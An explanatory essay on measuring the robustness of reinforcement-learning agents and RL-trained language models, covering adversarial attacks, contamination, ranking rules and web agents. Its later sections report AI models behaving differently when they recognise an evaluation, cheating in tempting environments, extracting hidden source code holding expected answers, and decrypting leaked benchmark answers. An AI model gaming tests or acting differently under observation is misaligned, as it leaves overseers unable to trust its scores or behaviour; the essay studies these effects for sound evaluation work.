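Getting a lower bound on the worst-case return from these tests requires knowing how much the return can change between them. Suppose it can't change by more than $L$ points per centimetre of insulation, and the test houses are $d$ centimetres apart. Every house in between is then within $d/2$ centimetres of a tested one, so its return is at most $Ld/2$ below the lowest test result. Such a limit on the rate of change is hard to establish for a neural network, and the number of tests grows quickly with the number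 of parameters. Five values for each of six parameters make 15,625 combinations. The main comparison in RobustRLlib changes one factor at a time, so it leaves nearly all such combinations untested.

### Adversaries that search for failures

An experimenter can search for points where an agent does badly instead of testing more points. The FGSM attack does this for a single image. A learned adversary plans further ahead. In ATLA, which Huan Zhang, Hongge Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, the adversary is an RL agent that can alter each observation by a limited amount and receives the negative of the other agent's reward. The two agents take turns learning.

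An adversary of this kind can exploit delayed effects. It might make a thermometer read half a degree high all evening, which does little harm at first but lets the walls cool, so the house is cold in the morning. An attack computed separately for each step doesn't take this later harm into account.

For testing, the experimenter freezes the agent and trains only the adversary. The agent's return against the trained adversary is still an upper bound on its worst-case return, because a better adversary may exist, but this bound is usually much tighter than the one random noise gives. A report therefore needs to state how long the adversary trained and how far it could alter the observations.

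Gu and colleagues used a language model as the adversary against PPO, which controlled a simulated four-legged robot. At intervals, the model received the robot's state and reward and returned an altered state. These attacks hurt PPO more than uniform noise from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8, and attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The language model may have found weak points, or it may have chosen larger changes, since uniform noise in that range averages only 0.5. Testing constant changes of 0.8 would distinguish these explanations.

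An attack must also suit the policy it targets. On Hopper, two of the five observation tests in RobustRLlib use a gradient attack that, according to the library's description, requires a policy without memory. ATLA-SA-PPO, which ranks first on observation shifts, has a memory of 100 steps, so an adversary trained against it would be a better test of its worst case.

Defences can also be applied while the policy is in use, without retraining it. They include clipping the inputs, averaging several observations and rejecting inputs that look abnormal. *RoAd-RL* (2026), which covers attacks on observations, warns in its review of earlier work that such defences often depend strongly on the environment and can reduce performance outside it, and it concludes that none works everywhere. For example, a heating controller that averages its last ten readings will react less to a single false spike,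 but it will also respond late when somebody opens a window.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the agent's environment, so a new opponent creates a distribution shift without any tampering with the agent's sensors. In *Adversarial Policies* (2020), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents against frozen agents in contests between simulated humanoid robots. The opponents needed less than 3 percent as much training as the agents had received.

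The opponents often won without appearing to play well. In a game where one robot tries to run past another, the adversary would fall over and writhe, and the runner lost its balance. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner went from losing 86 percent of games to winning 99 percent. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed, rather than by physically blocking it. Hiding the opponent is a poor general defence, because the runner then does worse against ordinary opponents.

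An agent can play well on average and still have this weakness. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an adversary that beat it in more than 97 percent of games while playing poorly by normal standards. Human experts learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Testing KataGo only against strong conventional opponents would have missed the weakness, because it would have scored almost perfectly.

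Training Go programs against known attacks helped only against those attacks. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences, including repeated training against new adversaries and a different network design. Some defences stopped the original attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat every defended program. A new adversary is a stronger test than the one an agent trained with, because testing against the same adversary closely resembles training.

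### How to turn results into a ranking

Researchers have no agreed way to decide which algorithm is better, even when they have all the results. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that this is why they still use modified forms of PPO a decade after its invention. He argues that every paper on an RL algorithm makes a claim about generalisation, because nobody cares about Atari scores for their own sake. Readers want to know whether an improvement will carry over to some other, unspecified problem. They can learn little about that from benchmark results, so they stay with PPO, which has a long record of success.

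The argument explains why, as Vinitsky says, new methods seem to spread when they accompany a famous result. Another explanation for PPO's survival is that it runs quickly when simulation takes little compute. In Chen and colleagues' timings on Walker2d, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours.

Vinitsky's remedy is to test on a very large number of benchmarks and keep the changes that improve on the previous best under a fixed ranking rule. He recommends fast simulators to make this feasible, but concedes that these give an advantage to algorithms like PPO and that the benchmarks may still not resemble the problems people care about.

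One family of rules comes from social choice theory, the study of voting. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot, Larson and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the order counts, so the choice of reference returns no longer matters. The shift adaptation scores from the grid experiment in the previous section show what can happen. If each of the five shifts is a voter, the majorities are:

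| Contest | Winner | Shifts in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A2C against PPO | A2C | Dynamics, initial state, reward |
| PPO against DQN | PPO | Observation, initial state, policy implementation |
| DQN against A2C | DQN | Dynamics, policy implementation, reward |

A2C beats PPO, PPO beats DQN and DQN beats A2C, each by three votes to two. If a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, all three algorithms tie at five points. DQN has the highest average score, at 0.65 against 0.62 for A2C and 0.60 for PPO. It also has the best worst-case score, at 0.449 against 0.446 for the next best. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which can assign probabilities to the algorithms instead of picking a single winner. Here it would give each algorithm a probability of one third.

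The cycle is a fair summary of these scores, but it depends on small differences. PPO beat DQN on policy implementation by only 0.02, over five runs each. If that result were reversed, DQN would beat both other algorithms. Voting does not measure the size of a difference, so it needs a rule for ties that accounts for uncertainty.

Whether a suite averages algorithms' scores or counts their wins, the result depends on which shifts it includes. If 212 of its 220 configurations alter the physics, it will favour algorithms that handle altered physics. The configurations have to be weighted according to the shifts a user expects.

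### Claims that stop at the tested shifts

Wibowo and colleagues recommend that researchers limit their claims to the shifts they tested. "DR-SAC is robust" would then become "DR-SAC had the best average on Hopper under five changes to the dynamics". The narrower claim is accurate, but Vinitsky's reader wants more than that because they are working on a different problem from Hopper.

A suite can test whether a ranking carries over to other shifts by ranking the algorithms on some of its shifts and checking the order on the rest. The published averages in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* allow a rough version of this test. Across the 17 policies, the rank correlation between success under static shifts and success under mid-episode shifts is about 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Success without any shift predicts the order under mid-episode shifts about as well, at 0.93, but predicts the order under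 static shifts less well, at 0.77.

The policies mostly stay in the same order, partly because the two weakest are at the bottom of every list. The benchmark's team stresses the reversals, such as FastWAM, which comes second without a shift and about tenth under static ones. An average over many shifts may still be a reasonable guide to an average over many others, even though it is a poor guide to any single shift. This check uses the same eight tasks on both sides, so it can't show that the order would hold for a different robot or job.

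## The same problems in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The robot policies in the last comparison learned largely from demonstrations. A language model also begins by imitating, learning to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of text. Developers then train many of these models further with RL. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and an episode is one answer or, for an agent, a series of steps such as clicks and commands. The model samples several answers to a question. A program checks them against the correct result, or a second model, called a reward model, scores them. An algorithm, commonly PPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), then updates the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

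GRPO has no critic. It compares each answer's reward with those of a group of other answers to the same question. For token $t$ of answer $i$, it calculates

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

and adjusts the weights to raise the average of $\ell_{i,t}$, taken first over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers. (The full version also has a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point.) Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage $A_i$ is positive if the answer did better than its group. The clipping is the same as in PPO. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

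### Thirty problems and one trained model

Researchers usually report pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it gives one answer to each. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small models 20 times each on three sets of mathematics problems, changing only the evaluation seed. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, and by up to 13 on AMC'23, which has 40. They describe this spread as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but with 30 independent answers a standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so 15 is probably a range. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on sets this small.

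Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models under the same conditions. Nine of these models were made by further training R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's output, with RL. They report that only one of the nine, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the benchmarks.

The paper's figures are slightly more favorable to the other models than that. STILL-3, for example, averaged 34.7 percent on AIME'24 over ten runs, against 28.7 for R1-Distill, with standard deviations of 5.5 and 4.8. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.02. One of the paper's charts instead compares the new models' averages with the spread of R1-Distill's individual runs, which is a poor test for the same reason as checking whether prediction intervals overlap. But if none of the nine models had improved, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower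 about 17 percent of the time.

All of these runs used different evaluation seeds on one downloaded model per method, as in the Atari tests of A2C and PPO, so they don't show how much a second training run would have gained.

Scores also depend on the test software, hardware and sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters and got AIME'24 scores that differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. Changing the temperature, which sets how random the sampling is, moved scores by up to 15 points.

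Much larger models have this problem as well. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test software, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning. With the same weights, the score tripled when the model could keep that reasoning and compress a long history instead of losing it. On one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

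### Harder problems or unfamiliar ones

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that RL-trained models did much worse on AIME'25 than on the previous year's competition, AIME'24, and interpret the drop as overfitting. But R1-Distill also scored lower on AIME'25 before the extra RL (22.3, compared with 28.7 on AIME'24), so the newer problems may simply be harder. Subtracting the score of the model each one was trained from removes most of this difference. The table gives the resulting gains in percentage points, calculated from the published averages.

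| Model | Starting point | Further training | Gain on AIME'24 | Gain on AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | RL | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RL | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | RL | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Supervised | 18.2 | 18.7 |

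Each gain has a standard error of roughly 1 to 3 points. LIMR and Oat-Zero lost their whole advantage on the newer problems, while DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of theirs. The paper's conclusion that current RL methods are "very susceptible to overfitting" fits only some of these models.

### Problems the model had already seen

LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had probably been trained on some of the AIME 2024 problems before any RL. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60 percent of a problem's text and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 20 percent of the AIME 2024 problems and none of the AIME 2025 problems. That 20 percent is six problems, while a gain of 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 amounts to only two or three.

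This kind of overlap between training and test data, called contamination, was worse on MATH-500, a popular set of 500 problems. The model completed 54.6 percent of the truncated texts exactly and gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of them without having seen the whole question. Llama3.1-8B, a model from another developer, completed 3.8 percent. On LiveMathBench, a set released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any, which makes it unlikely that Qwen is just good at guessing how mathematics problems end.

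Contamination helps to explain why several teams found that RL improved Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Wu and colleagues repeated this with GRPO and found that random rewards noticeably raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but either barely improved Llama's score or lowered it.

The clipping in GRPO can produce such a gain even when the rewards carry no information. If rewards are random, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel out on average while the probability stays within the clipping range. Once it leaves the range, only pushes back towards the range remain. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6, so clipping can correct it in either direction. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only correct this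 token upward. Random rewards therefore strengthen tokens that the model already gives a high probability, and on a memorised problem those tokens often form the right answer.

To test the idea on problems the model couldn't have memorised, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer problems, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

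The experiment is weaker evidence that memorization explains the whole gain on MATH-500, because the two sets differ in more than how new their problems are. The newer set is all arithmetic, while MATH-500 mostly isn't. The arithmetic rewards also gave partial credit for close answers, whereas the MATH-500 rewards were all or nothing. Newly written problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better control.

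Some of the gain came from a starting score that was too low, which inflated every improvement measured from it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores much lower when its input is wrapped in the standard chat format, which it had not been trained to use. Much of the apparent progress during RL only brought the model back to the score it already had without that format.

A low completion rate doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, either. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* and similar follow-ups look for memorised answers inside the network, but *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) warns that methods for detecting contamination can easily fail in reasoning models. Agents that search the web can also find answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how benchmark answers had leaked into papers,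 blog posts and code repositories that a model could find through search. In some cases the model recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce worked answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two under distribution shift, using a game called GeneralPoints and a visual navigation task called V-IRL. After training, the experimenters changed either the written rules (in a card game, for instance, a jack might be worth 11 instead of 10) or what the model saw. Models trained with RL generalised to both kinds of change, while those trained with SFT tended to memorise the training rules and struggled with the new ones.

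This is closer to a proper test of robustness than a new set of competition problems, because the experimenters know what changed. However, the RL models had already gone through SFT, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format. The comparison is therefore between adding RL and adding more SFT, so it doesn't show that RL could replace SFT.

Hochlehnert and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They found that SFT models improved consistently on the older benchmarks and held up comparatively well on AIME'25, as OpenThinker does in the table above. But OpenThinker learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, while the RL models mostly had to find good answers themselves. The models also had different starting points. OpenThinker's success shows that good worked answers are valuable, but it is weak evidence about whether SFT generalises better than RL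 from the same data. SFT can also overfit. OpenThinker2 scored 53.0 on AIME'24, up from OpenThinker's 30.5, but its MATH-500 score was lower, at 81.6 compared with 88.3.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, attributes RL's better generalization to the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the examples used for SFT. GRPO does some filtering automatically, since every answer to a question that is far too easy or far too hard for the model gets an advantage of zero. If filtered SFT matched RL, the difference found in the original comparison would reflect which examples a model learns from. The same paper notes that SFT on a stronger model's answers already matches or beats RL in some cases.

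These results aren't yet enough to rank the methods. A fair comparison would start both methods from the same model weights, train them on the same questions with a similar amount of computing, and then test the resulting models under the same rule changes at several strengths. It would also need several training runs per method.

### Web agents on altered sites

Agents that operate websites face changes closer to those in a house or a robot. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests four methods for learning reusable skills, such as a stored procedure for creating a project. The methods run on existing language models and store what they learn outside the weights, so the paper compares skill libraries rather than RL algorithms.

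The benchmark has 355 tasks on three systems: GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (web pages). A contextual shift moves the site to another version or theme, a perceptual shift changes the layout and the labels in the page's code, and an execution shift adds pop-ups that block the agent's clicks. The goal and the scoring stay the same, and people checked that a solution exists in every condition. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four methods and calculated from the published results.

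| Site | No further shift | Perceptual shift | Execution shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.4 | 41.1 | 22.0 |
| Changed version or theme | 35.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |

The main figures are 41.0 percent without perturbation, 35.2 with a perceptual shift and 18.7 with an execution shift. The 41.0 is misleading as a baseline because it averages both sites, so it already includes the contextual shift. Compared with the original site, the figure is 10.9 points lower with a new version and 5.3 points lower with a perceptual shift.

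The design also tests whether combined shifts make each other worse. Success falls to 77 percent of its original rate on the changed site and to 47 percent with the pop-ups. If the two effects multiplied, the success rate under both would be 16.8 percent, compared with the measured 15.4 percent. This result shows little sign of the sudden collapse seen when robot policies faced two shifts at once.

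Chen, Zhou and Li attribute much of the loss to skills that still suit the task but no longer work on the page, but their measurements suggest that these skills play a more limited role. On the original site with pop-ups, the ASI method used a learned skill only 0.29 times per task, and 55 percent of those calls failed. So at most about 16 percent of tasks included a failed call, yet success fell by 29 percentage points. The rest of the loss presumably comes from how the underlying language model handles pop-ups. Running an agent without learned skills under all six conditions would measure that effect.

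Their remedy keeps the skill library fixed and reorders the possible actions according to what the current page allows. With pop-ups on the original site, it raised ASI's success rate from 26.7 to 33.2 percent. It also raised the rate from 52.8 to 56.7 percent without any shift, so only about 2.6 of the 6.5 points are specific to the pop-ups. The paper supports the idea with a bound on dynamic regret, which shows that the average regret per episode shrinks as episodes accumulate if the total change in the environment stays limited. The proof covers an idealised agent with a finite list of states, a condition that real web pages don't meet.

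Agents trained to use other software tools may be just as fragile. Chen, Zhou and Li cite work by Lv and colleagues in which tool-using agents performed worse when the tools' interfaces and specifications differed from those in training.

### Sessions that never restart

Ordinary benchmarks and most RL training for agents give the agent a clean start on each task. In real use, a coding assistant may handle one request after another while its conversation, notes and files pile up. *No Reset* (2026) removes the clean start from GAIA2, a benchmark by Froger and colleagues, so that an agent solves up to 20 tasks in a single session.

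In Wibowo and colleagues' terms, task 20 of a long session has a different initial state from the same task in a fresh session, and the agent created the difference. Notes left over from earlier tasks may help or mislead it. A low score late in a session isn't enough to show that leftover files did harm, because the later tasks may be harder. Running each task both in a fresh session and at several positions in a long one would separate the effect of the files from task difficulty, and would give the protocol the control group it needs. Each repeat would then have to cover the whole session, since one bad file can lower the scores on every task after it.

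### A test that changes the agent's behaviour

A heating controller can tell a test from ordinary use only if its sensor readings differ, but a language model can read the instructions, notice that a task looks artificial and guess what the examiner wants. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models at OpenAI in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. In each long task, an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluations than in real use.

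Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, as real situations can only be roughly matched to artificial ones. The follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the instructions. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's true objective and naming a false one had substantial, opposite effects on success. This doesn't prove that wrong guesses about the objective cause the gap, since naming the objective also tells the agent what to do. But Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong objective, which fits that explanation.

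An informal experiment found the opposite of OpenAI's results on one detail. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. Adding one line that told the model the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the results very tentative, and these figures come from a single environment. They may not conflict with OpenAI's, because the added line also told the model what the benchmark measures.

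If both results hold, an evaluation can make a model look better or worse than it is in use, depending on the model and the wording, so no fixed correction will work for test scores. The results also mean that moving from test to use can be a distribution shift even when the task stays the same, though they don't compare RL with other training methods.

Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a success rewards the exploit, but counting it as a failure makes cheating indistinguishable from lack of skill. It is better to report the score under each rule, along with the number of cheating runs, just as CoinRun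 needs separate counts of deaths and missed coins.

Building the test from real use can narrow the gap. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, takes the beginnings of anonymised conversations from a recent deployment and simulates how a new model would continue them. This makes the test harder for the model to recognise and includes situations an examiner might not have thought of. But the original conversations were with an older model, and people would make different requests of a new model with new abilities. The test would lack those requests, just as a heating log can lack data for a fan at full speed.

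### Which methods carry over

Paired comparisons work well for language models. An experimenter can give two models the same problems and compare them problem by problem, which removes the variation due to difficulty. An experimenter can also run one agent on the same web task with and without pop-ups. Sharing a sampling seed helps much less, because once two answers differ by a single token, everything after it can differ, much as one extra random draw changes the weather in a heating simulator. Scores also vary between computing clusters, so both runs in a pair need the same hardware.

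Severity sweeps also work for language models if the change has a natural scale. The arithmetic problems can be scaled by number of steps, so an experimenter could train a model on five-step problems and test it on problems with 1 to 20 steps. Longer calculations are harder as well as less familiar, so the experimenter also needs a second model trained on long problems to show what score was attainable. The frequency of pop-ups could be varied in the same way, but a new version of GitLab has no obvious position on any scale.

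Language models lack a known training distribution. DR-SAC's experimenters know which motor strengths it trained on, so they can say which tests are out-of-distribution. Nobody can do the same for a model trained on much of the web. Developers know which questions they used for RL, so they can say that a task is new relative to that stage, but the model may have learned it earlier. Generating problems after the model's release rules out exact copies in the training data, but the data may still contain thousands of similar problems that account for much of a high score.
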